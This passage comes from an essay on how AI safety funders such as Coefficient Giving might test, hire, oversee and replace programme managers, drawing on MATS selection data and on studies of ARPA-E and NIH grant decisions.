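| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |
| Cheated by misusing AI | 24 | 12% |

This result is modest, and it may overstate what the test can do. Mentors seem to have known the scores when they made their lists, so the two may match partly because mentors relied on the test. The comparison also includes no data from after anyone started work, and mentors can share the same mistaken idea of good taste.

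MATS caught 24 applicants misusing AI, and nobody knows how many others did so without being caught. Those 24 averaged 64.2, almost the same as the top group's 64.4, so a grader who saw only the scores would have put them among the best candidates.

Coefficient faces the same difficulty. Zealley says it is designing tests around skills that language models can't easily replicate, such as judgment in complex situations, and trying formats that include video. The TASTE results suggest that choosing between safety proposals is currently one of these skills. But a model can still supply the arguments, literature review and polished prose around a candidate's choice. It seems better to let candidates use AI, as most funders will on the job, and then question them live about what they wrote.

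### A sample test for an alignment programme manager

The following test takes just under seven hours, within the range Coefficient advertised. The times and marks are only a suggestion.

| Task | Minutes | Marks | What earns marks | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better proposal in four pairs and state confidence | 80 | 15 | Matching answers on which several assessors independently agreed, with suitable confidence | Prefers fashionable or well-written work to important work |
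| Predict the results of ten finished but unpublished experiments | 60 | 15 | Accurate probabilities | Wrong or overconfident beliefs about how methods behave |
| Investigate a polished proposal that contains a serious flaw | 90 | 20 | Finding the flaw and asking the right next question | Trusts presentation or a famous name |
| Reshape a $50,000 request from a strong researcher | 45 | 10 | A better plan that the applicant might accept | Can only approve or reject |
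| Propose a project that nobody has applied to run | 75 | 20 | A real gap, a plausible founder and an early sign of failure | Has no view of what the field needs |
| Write to an applicant to refuse a grant | 20 | 5 | A clear decision and an honest reason | Misleads people in order to be kind |
| Defend a recommendation in a live call | 40 | 15 | Changing position for a good argument and holding it against a bad one | Gives way to pressure, can't change their mind, or didn't do the thinking |

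The experiments task avoids much of the trouble with assessors' opinions because its answers are facts. The funder can ask grantees for unpublished results and describe only the set-up to candidates. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post suggested recruiting people with strong records in forecasting competitions, on the theory that the same ability makes good grantmakers. This task would measure forecasting within the candidate's own subject, but not whether they can tell an important experiment from a trivial one with a predictable result.

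The comparison of proposals gets less weight than might be expected because four pairs provide little evidence about a candidate. Even fifteen would be too few to rank good candidates. With a pass mark of 11 out of 15, someone who guesses will pass about 6% of the time. A candidate who is right 65% of the time will pass in about 35% of attempts, and one who matches the researchers' 77% will still fail a quarter of the time. Fifteen separate pairs would also take five hours at ten minutes a proposal. The funder should use this task to start a conversation about the candidate's reasons, and treat a very low score as a warning.

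Two assessors should mark each written answer without knowing the candidate's name or each other's scores. They should record how confident they are, discuss any large differences and then settle the mark. It helps if one works on theory and the other on experiments. Before reading the project proposals, each assessor can write down what they would most like to fund. The funder can then check whether assessors consistently give better marks to candidates who agree with them, and correct for this bias if they do.

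Existing grantmakers should take the test too, with their answers mixed among the candidates'. If they don't do better than people the funder was about to reject, either the test is measuring the wrong thing or the funder has been overestimating its staff.

A seven-hour test puts off people who think they have little chance. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post thought Coefficient's bar already discourages promising candidates who have little time for an intense application and aren't yet sure they would be good at the work. A funder should start with a half-hour exercise and send the full test only to people with a realistic prospect of an offer, perhaps one in three. Someone who has already managed a regranting budget could skip the tasks their record covers.

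### The dispute over the bar

A funder with a good test must still decide what score is high enough. Muehlhauser gave one reason for Coefficient's high bar, that managers' time is scarce, and said there were several others but didn't list them.

In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one critic replied that a shortage of managers hardly justifies leaving millions of dollars in an account for another year, and suspected that some people set the bar too high because they enjoy belonging to a "talent-dense" organisation. Another said that Coefficient should hire more managers. A third asked why it didn't keep rounds open longer or accept slightly weaker grantmakers.

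Hiring more managers is sensible advice, but it may take a year or more to act on, since good managers of grantmakers are even harder to find than grantmakers. Until then, each new junior hire takes up time that someone could have spent on grants. Muehlhauser's reason is therefore valid, though he didn't say how much time is lost.

A better argument for a high bar is that a weak programme manager can do lasting harm. They might fund a project that gives false assurance about a dangerous model, or draw good researchers into a bad agenda for years. Grantees come to depend on renewals, so a successor can't always undo these decisions quickly. One commenter thought a past Coefficient grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight, and took it as a sign that grantmakers need to be careful. But they thought publicly examining the mistake would do more good than competing for more talented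 staff.

Another critic proposed choosing at random from everyone above the bar. Selection tests are imprecise enough that the difference between the top candidate and the third is often noise, so a funder might lose little by choosing randomly and could get a more varied team. It wouldn't help in the rounds Muehlhauser describes, where too few people clear the bar.

### What an empty post costs

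We can calculate what each side would have to believe. Suppose a new programme manager would grant $30 million in the first year, and let *v* be the value of each of those dollars relative to a dollar granted by existing staff. If *v* is 0.8, the new manager's grants do 80% as much good per dollar.

If the funder hires nobody, the money waits a year and loses a fraction *d* of its value. Hiring also uses up supervisors' time, which prevents them from making $5 million of other grants. That is about a tenth of the $47 million that each of Coefficient's technical investigators moved on average in 2025. Hiring pays in the first year if:

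30*v* > 30(1 − *d*) + 5

If delayed money loses 30% of its value in a year, the right-hand side is 26, so *v* must exceed 0.87. If it loses only 10%, the right-hand side is 32 and *v* must exceed 1.07. In that case the funder should turn down someone exactly as good as its current staff, because the new grants wouldn't make up for the supervisors' lost time.

This assumes that existing staff can spend the money next year. If next year's team is also too small, it will already be fully occupied with that year's grants, and the $30 million will go on waiting. The bar then falls:

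| When existing staff could spend the money | Minimum *v* if money loses 30% a year | Minimum *v* if money loses 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.87 | 1.07 |
| In two years | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| In three years | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Never | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The rule is also a little too strict with candidates, since it treats the $5 million of forgone grants as permanently lost. If supervisors could make those grants a year later, the figures in the top row would drop to 0.75 and 0.92.

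The required *v* also depends on the size of the portfolio. When delay costs 30%, someone who moves $100 million with the same supervision would need a *v* of only 0.75, while someone who moves $10 million would need 1.2. A high bar is therefore easier to defend for junior staff who handle small grants than for people who could take over a large portfolio.

These numbers suggest that Coefficient's hiring bar may be too high. Coefficient says that a year's delay is harmful, regularly hires fewer people than it planned and still reports a shortage of staff. That puts it in the left-hand column and probably below the top row, where even people clearly weaker than its current grantmakers would be worth hiring. It could still be right to refuse them if many would do harm. Suppose nine in ten marginal hires have a *v* of 0.8, but the tenth has a *v* of −2, doing twice as much harm per dollar as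 an ordinary grant does good. The average is then 0.52, which is below the bar if the money would otherwise go unspent for two years and just above it if the money would go unspent for three. The funder can reduce the harm by having an experienced colleague approve the new person's grants for the first six months.

The bar should be lower if the funder is willing to let people go. Suppose a group of candidates perform identically in the test, but half turn out to have a *v* of 1.2 and half 0.4. Their average is 0.8, so with a 30% loss and a one-year wait, the funder loses the equivalent of $2 million per hire in the first year. If it then keeps only those with a *v* of 1.2, and the same conditions hold, it gains $10 million a year from each of them. That is $5 million a year for every person it originally hired, which more than makes up for the first-year loss.

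A weak hire costs a funder much more when the number of posts is fixed. Under the same assumptions, someone with a *v* of 0.9 gains the funder $1 million in the first year. But if a candidate with a *v* of 1.3 would have filled the post the following year, keeping the weaker hire costs the funder $12 million for each further year they stay. Coefficient's unfilled vacancies suggest that it doesn't have this problem at present. A small funder with money for only one programme manager has much better reason to wait, provided it has grounds to expect stronger candidates next time.

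## Managing a programme that depends on a few people's judgment

A programme manager's research taste affects which proposals arrive, which ones the funder can understand and which ones it pays for. At Coefficient, where technical investigators directed an average of about $47 million each in 2025, one person's blind spot could leave a line of alignment research unfunded.

### How one person's taste shapes a portfolio

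In *That seems like a very nonstandard use of the term “Constellation”*, a collection of his forum comments, Max Nadeau gives the fullest account of what a single hire changed. Nadeau thought that Coefficient would have made fewer and weaker grants in interpretability and alignment theory without his colleague Mendel. Better proposals came in because Mendel helped write the parts of a call for proposals that dealt with those subjects, gave applicants advice that Nadeau couldn't have given, and started projects that Nadeau wouldn't have thought of or had time for. Mendel was also better at telling strong proposals from weak ones. Because he could assess proposals faster and was more comfortable defending them, the team made more grants in a wider range of areas.

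The call for proposals strongly influenced what researchers submitted. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, said it expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months. The announcement, written by Mendel, Nadeau and Favaloro, covered 21 research areas. Technical advisers had helped draw up the list, and the funder was open to many kinds of grant, but a researcher whose idea was not on the list had some reason not to apply. Two people can also be enough to recommend a very large grant. Coefficient Giving names Mendel and MacDermott, who had joined only in January, as the grantmakers who recommended more than $70 million for Redwood.

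The best-known successes, the Theorem and MATS grants, began much smaller. The first MATS cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, according to Berger's account in Hazell's essay, and the programme now admits 4% to 7% of applicants. Berger doesn't say who recommended the original grant, so it is weaker evidence about any one person's taste than Mendel's grant to Theorem's founders.

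Funders chose both examples. Muehlhauser writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that Coefficient has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015. If one small grant in a hundred grew into a major organisation no matter who picked it, 300 grants would produce about three such successes, with a 95% chance of at least one. Muehlhauser also says his organisation has learned from what its grants did or did not achieve, but it rarely publishes the failures. Hazell advises anyone who needs better evidence before becoming a grantmaker to ask grantmakers directly for less obvious examples. A funder could provide more convincing evidence by picking 20 of its three-year-old grants at random and publishing what became of each.

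Coefficient could also test Nadeau's claim, since Mendel has moved to its special projects team. If the technical team's theory and interpretability grants depended on his knowledge, they should have become fewer or weaker after he moved, unless someone with similar knowledge took over or he still advises on them.

### What grantmakers may be overlooking

One commenter thinks Coefficient overlooks the hardest alignment problems because most of its grantmakers don't understand them well enough, but agrees that one hire can change a lot and counts Mendel as a partial exception. The commenter attributes some of the problem to organisational inertia, but mostly blames the conversations that grantmakers have. Nearly everyone who explains the hard problems to Coefficient is also asking it to fund a project, so its staff have good reason to discount what they hear. A funder could reduce this difficulty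 fairly cheaply by paying a few researchers to spend a day arguing with its staff about the field, on the condition that nobody pitches a project.

In *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), the researcher Dan Braun complained that jobs and funding discourage ambitious research, by which he meant work on fundamental problems that could greatly improve people's ability to control AI. His examples included the theory of deep learning, some interpretability, and agent foundations, which is the mathematical study of systems that pursue goals. Such proposals are hard to judge because they seldom have short-term milestones and often come from people without a conventional record. Braun said he mainly wanted to thank those who take the risk of doing this research, and didn't know whether grantmakers could fix the problem.

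One commenter disagreed with him about funding but agreed about jobs, because AI companies push people towards whatever is currently important. A harsher view in the thread was that people on LessWrong are too credulous about ambitious ideas, and that interpretability had probably harmed the field by occupying researchers who could have done something better. Another participant thought that trying to be ambitious often makes research worse, because people pass over interesting questions they don't yet know how to scale up.

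Nadeau replied that he could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the previous year for technical work by people who wanted to reduce the risk of misaligned AI, knew the arguments on LessWrong well and were using mathematical methods to get stronger guarantees of safety. That is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away in total. He didn't say it was enough, and Coefficient would like to spend more.

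This is good evidence that ambitious mathematical work can get funding. It doesn't address the first commenter's complaint, which is about which projects Coefficient understands well enough to choose. Nadeau's definition would cover both brilliant and hopeless theory projects.

Better judges are hard to find. One commenter with long experience around grantmaking guessed that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate the most unusual proposals. The commenter's first choices were "the same 10-20 people I wish were doing everything", who have strong opinions and projects of their own. The commenter was 80% confident in this picture, but had never been present for a decision about such a project. Braun observed, more hopefully, that funders ask top interpretability researchers about proposals far less often than those researchers could manage.

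A single appointment wouldn't solve the problem, because a funder that replaced a programme manager who favours experiments with one who favours theory would just have different gaps in what it funds.

### What studies of science funders found

ARPA-E, the US energy research agency, offers the closest test of individual judgment, because its programme directors receive outside reviews of each proposal but don't have to follow them. Formally, they only recommend projects to the agency's head, who nearly always agrees. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) examined 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, with an average of three reviews each. ARPA-E selected 31% of the proposals.

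For each programme, Goldstein and Kearney compared the proposals the director chose with those that had the highest average scores. One director chose nine of 74 battery proposals, for example, so any winner that was not among the nine highest averages counted as "promoted". Directors had promoted 55% of the 165 finished projects, which cost $393 million in total. If they had ignored the scores completely, the figure would have been close to 69%, the share of proposals that ARPA-E turned down.

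The directors tended to choose proposals that at least one reviewer had rated highly, and a low score from another reviewer didn't seem to deter them. They also favoured proposals that reviewers called creative over others in the same programme with the same average score. Reviewers used the word "creative" in only 2% of reviews.

The promoted projects were about as likely as the others to produce a publication, a patent application or commercial progress such as private investment, but these comparisons are imprecise. Promoted projects were 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication, give or take roughly 15 points, so they could have done considerably worse or somewhat better. Projects that a ranking by lowest score would have excluded were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application, though that may be chance, since it was one of 15 comparisons.

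Goldstein and Kearney also couldn't see what became of the high-scoring proposals that the directors rejected, some of which might have beaten the projects chosen instead. The study therefore shows that directors used their freedom to build a different portfolio, with no obvious early harm to results, but it doesn't show whether that portfolio was better. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) is favourable to the directors' autonomy, but it isn't independent support, because Goldstein and Kearney's analysis began as consulting work for it.

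An expert's knowledge of a field comes with personal preferences. The economist Danielle Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, tried to separate the two using almost 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. NIH committees have permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary members, who have less influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of members but by different numbers of permanent members.

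Judging quality was difficult because NIH had rejected most of the applications. Li solved this by matching each application's title to papers that the applicant published soon afterwards. This works at NIH because researchers often apply with nearly finished research and publish it whether or not they get the grant.

Each additional permanent committee member who was close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a moderate improvement in quality would. But committees were also much better at recognising good work by such applicants. Li estimated that removing the influence of these connections would lower the quality of funded research by 2% to 3%. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), cautiously concludes that the benefits of expertise only "weakly" outweigh the harm from bias. Li also warned in the American Economic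 Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) that favouritism might discourage outsiders from entering science, which her estimate doesn't measure.

A programme manager who decides alone has both the expertise and the bias, but no committee of 25 to 50 people to dilute the bias. The gain is also small, at a few per cent, and it justifies letting people assess work close to their own only as long as somebody else oversees them.

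The best evidence against staff discretion also comes from NIH. Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, studied a postdoctoral fellowship in which staff often depart from the reviewers' ranking. According to *Does Peer Review Identify the Best Science?*, the study compared fellows who won on their ranking with fellows whom staff had picked. The reviewers' ranking better predicted who would go on to an independent research career.

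But staff could only use their discretion on people the ranking would have left out, and if the ranking is at all informative, those people should do worse on average. To know whether staff chose badly, we would need to compare their picks with the applicants they passed over. The result is still a good reason to collect reviews.

None of these studies covered alignment research, and they measured early outputs, citations and careers, which are poor guides to whether research made AI safer. Taken together, they support letting one well-informed person make the final decision after reading several independent opinions. They don't support letting that person decide without anyone else reviewing the proposal.

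### A second programme manager with different views

The most useful check on a programme manager is a colleague who understands the research and disagrees about what matters. How much this helps depends on the approval rule. Suppose 100 proposals arrive, of which 20 are good, ten in theory and ten in experiments on current models. Each manager recognises 70% of the good ones in their own area and 30% in the other, and mistakenly likes 10% of the weak ones. If they judge independently, the results are:

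| Who must approve | Good proposals funded | Weak proposals funded |
|---|---|---|
| One manager, working alone | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| Either of two managers | 16 of 20 | 15 of 80 |
| Both managers | 4 of 20 | 1 of 80 |

A funder with money to spare should let either manager approve a grant, because it will fund six more good projects along with seven more weak ones. If both managers had to agree, it would fund less than half as many good projects as it would with a single manager. Requiring agreement makes sense only where a bad grant could do serious harm, for instance by making models more dangerous.

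Even at the top of Coefficient's pay scale, a second senior manager's salary would be less than 1% of a $47 million portfolio, so the hard part is finding the person. A small funder could settle for a researcher who works one day a week. The Long-Term Future Fund covered several viewpoints this way, and *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* describes a rotating part-time staff that usually included people doing AI safety research.

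The arrangement is failing if the two managers almost never disagree, or if they have stopped reading each other's proposals. In the second case, each manager is working alone with no one checking their judgment.

### Outside reviewers whose advice does not bind

Outside reviewers can cover subjects that neither manager knows. If three reviewers each spend three hours per proposal on 60 proposals a year, at $150 an hour, they cost $81,000 a year. Reviews also add a week or two to each decision unless the manager investigates in the meantime, so a funder might skip them for small or urgent grants.

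The reviewers should send in their opinions before seeing anyone else's. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities scored 97 projects and then saw other people's scores. The evaluators were more likely to lower a score after seeing criticism than to raise it after seeing praise. A group discussion could therefore lead reviewers to reject a proposal with a single enthusiastic supporter, the kind ARPA-E's directors liked.

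A manager who overrides the reviewers should write a paragraph explaining why. Even NIH has had trouble with this, though its staff depart from score order for fewer than 4% of applications to its main grant programme. In *Selected NIH Institutes Met Requirements to Document Peer Review*, the US health department's inspector general told NIH to update its guidance on justifying such exceptions.

A funder can check whether the system works by repeating Goldstein and Kearney's calculation on its own grants. The calculation finds the share of grants that were promoted, meaning that the manager funded them even though their review scores alone would not have qualified them. If the manager promotes nothing, the reviewers are making the decisions. If the share of promoted grants is as high as the share of proposals the funder refuses, the manager's choices follow the reviews no more closely than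 random choices would. At ARPA-E, 55% of grants were promoted and 69% of proposals were refused, which shows that directors paid some attention to reviewers but often disagreed with them.

### A budget for dissenting picks

Each programme manager could spend perhaps a tenth of their portfolio on grants that colleagues and reviewers think are mistakes. For someone responsible for $47 million a year, that is $4.7 million. The approver could block these grants only for legal reasons, a conflict of interest or a risk of serious harm. Lightcone Commons goes further and gives no donor a veto over another's grants.

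Most of these grants will probably achieve little, and the funder has to accept that in advance. If it questions the manager about every disappointment, the manager will soon fund safe projects instead.

Staff may also leave the money unspent. NSF's EAGER scheme lets staff fund radical ideas without outside peer review. The Good Science Project cites a 2014 report in *Science* that after five years the scheme was spending only a fifth of what some senior officials wanted. The lack of outside reviewers was meant to encourage staff, but it seems to have made them nervous. An unspent dissent budget is the clearest sign of failure. It is worse if most of the money goes to the manager's friends, so somebody should check the list of recipients every year.

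### Written predictions

One participant in Braun's thread thought MATS had failed to teach research taste because nobody had a good enough way to tell whether people were improving. Another agreed about the cause but thought "failed" was too strong. Programme managers also lack a good enough way to tell whether their judgment is improving.

It can help if, before approving a grant, the manager writes down three predictions that will come true or false within a year or two, with a probability for each. These might be a 70% chance that the group will hire two researchers by June, a 50% chance that its method will work on a larger model, and a 30% chance that a named sceptic will call the result useful. A colleague can score each prediction by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% prediction scores 0.09 if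 it comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% averages 0.25.

It takes many predictions to judge whether a programme manager is well calibrated. If only 70% of the predictions a manager makes with 80% confidence come true, bad luck is a plausible explanation after 30 predictions but an unlikely one after 120. A manager who makes 40 grants a year, with three predictions for each, would need at least a year to make 120 predictions, and longer to find out whether they came true.

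The scores are also weak evidence of whether the funder chose the right projects. To assess that, the manager can also compare each project with a grant that is only just worth making. In the discussion of *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, a grantmaker describes asking whether one expensive grant would be better than several of these "breakeven" grants with the same total cost. A colleague who repeats the comparison two years later will see whether the manager was too generous.

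The funder should look up its rejected applicants at the same time. Li's matching method would miss many of them, because a rejected researcher may never do the project. But a few will have found money elsewhere.

This might take half an hour per grant, plus a few days a year for scoring. The exercise is failing if managers predict only easy things, such as whether a report will arrive on time, or if nobody has scored last year's predictions.

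### When a manager with 30 grants leaves

A funder should name a programme manager's successor long before it needs one. The successor reads the manager's notes, meets the main grantees and sits in on difficult decisions, which might take half a day a week. Once a year, the manager can go away for a month while the successor makes all the decisions. If decisions wait until the manager returns, the funder still depends too heavily on the manager.

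Suppose a manager with 30 active grants gives two months' notice. The successor could spend a week on each grant and decide it afresh, but that would take 150 of the roughly 200 working days in a year and leave little time for new proposals. It is quicker to sort the grants first:

| Grants | Situation | Decision | Successor's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Over a year left, going to plan | Hand over unchanged | Half a day each |
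| 8 | Established groups with less than six months' money | Renew for six months on the same terms | One day each |
| 6 | Unusual projects that only the departing manager understands well | Hand over, with an outside reviewer and a date for deciding | Five days each |
| 4 | Milestones missed, and the manager already has doubts | Close, with three months' money | Two days each |

This takes 52 days. If each of the eight established groups spends $1 million a year, renewing them all for six months costs $4 million. Perhaps two would have failed a proper review, in which case the funder wastes $1 million. Without the short renewals, all eight would run short of money while the successor is still reading, and their best researchers may start looking for other jobs.

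The six unusual projects are the hardest to hand over. A successor with different taste will be tempted to close them, and may be right, but the funder hired the departing manager partly to see value where others didn't. The funder should let each project run to the end of its current grant unless it misses a milestone or turns out to be harmful. For each project, the departing manager should record what would count as success, what worries them most and who else understands the work.

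The departing manager should propose the four closures before leaving, because they know the history and can explain the decision to the grantees. A colleague should confirm the closures in case the manager has a grudge or is about to join a competitor of one of the groups. The funder can also shrink a grant instead of closing it. *Know when to fold 'em* (2020) describes how ARPA-E's staff can abandon, shrink or expand a project, and a successor could cut a failing programme down to the one experiment that still looks useful.

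In the first week, the funder should also write to all 30 grantees to introduce the successor and ask what they believe the old manager promised them. Some will remember encouraging conversations as commitments, and it is better to find this out before the money is due. The successor should also ask for realistic end dates. In Goldstein and Kearney's data, the average ARPA-E project was supposed to last 2.2 years but took 2.7.

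It helps if the former manager remains available. According to her METR profile, Cotra still contributed to Coefficient's strategy on AI giving in the year after she led its technical programme. Mendel still works at Coefficient Giving, so his former teammates can ask him why he made a grant. A funder whose manager leaves for a frontier lab can't count on either arrangement. It could pay for a few days of the person's time over the following six months and avoid discussing grants that might affect the new employer.

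### How many juniors a senior manager can train

Hiring plenty of juniors and waiting for them to develop is a slow way to avoid all this, because juniors learn largely from senior people and, as Muehlhauser described, experienced managers are in short supply. A part-time grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund wrote in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* that most of the lessons had come from consulting more senior grantmakers and other advisers, rather than from seeing how their own grants turned out.

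Suppose a senior manager can spend 20 hours a week on supervision, and each junior needs six hours a week for the first six months and two hours after that. She can take three juniors at first. Six months later those three need only six hours between them, so she can add two more, and then one every six months until she has eight at the end of the second year. If she had hired all eight on the first day, they would have needed 48 hours a week, so some would have had to guess and their grants would have gone out without proper checks.

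These 20 hours are half of her working week. If she would otherwise grant $47 million a year, supervision reduces her own grantmaking by about $23 million, which her first juniors have to make up. They probably will if they handle renewals and simple applications, which need less taste, but they may not if she asks them to start organisations.

A funder can free up a senior programme manager's time by giving other people the work that doesn't need her. MATS lists a chief of staff and a programme operations associate on Coefficient's technical team, and people in these roles can take over scheduling, budgets and paperwork. Outside reviewers can answer some of the junior staff's technical questions. But she still has to discuss hard cases with the junior staff, such as whether to trust an applicant whose references disagree.

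Promoting juniors relieves the shortage for longer. If the best of the first three can supervise others after two years, the team gains perhaps 10 or 20 hours a week for training. A funder that expects to grow should look for signs of management ability in its first junior hires, even though they will have nobody to manage for some time.

Staff who all train under one person may learn to like the same research. A team of eight could then have no more variety of opinion than its manager, and would be much harder to correct than one person, because each grant would appear to have several independent supporters. Junior staff should spend their first year with two senior people who disagree, or with one senior colleague and an outside researcher from the other side of the field. They should also write down their own view of a proposal before they hear what their manager thinks.
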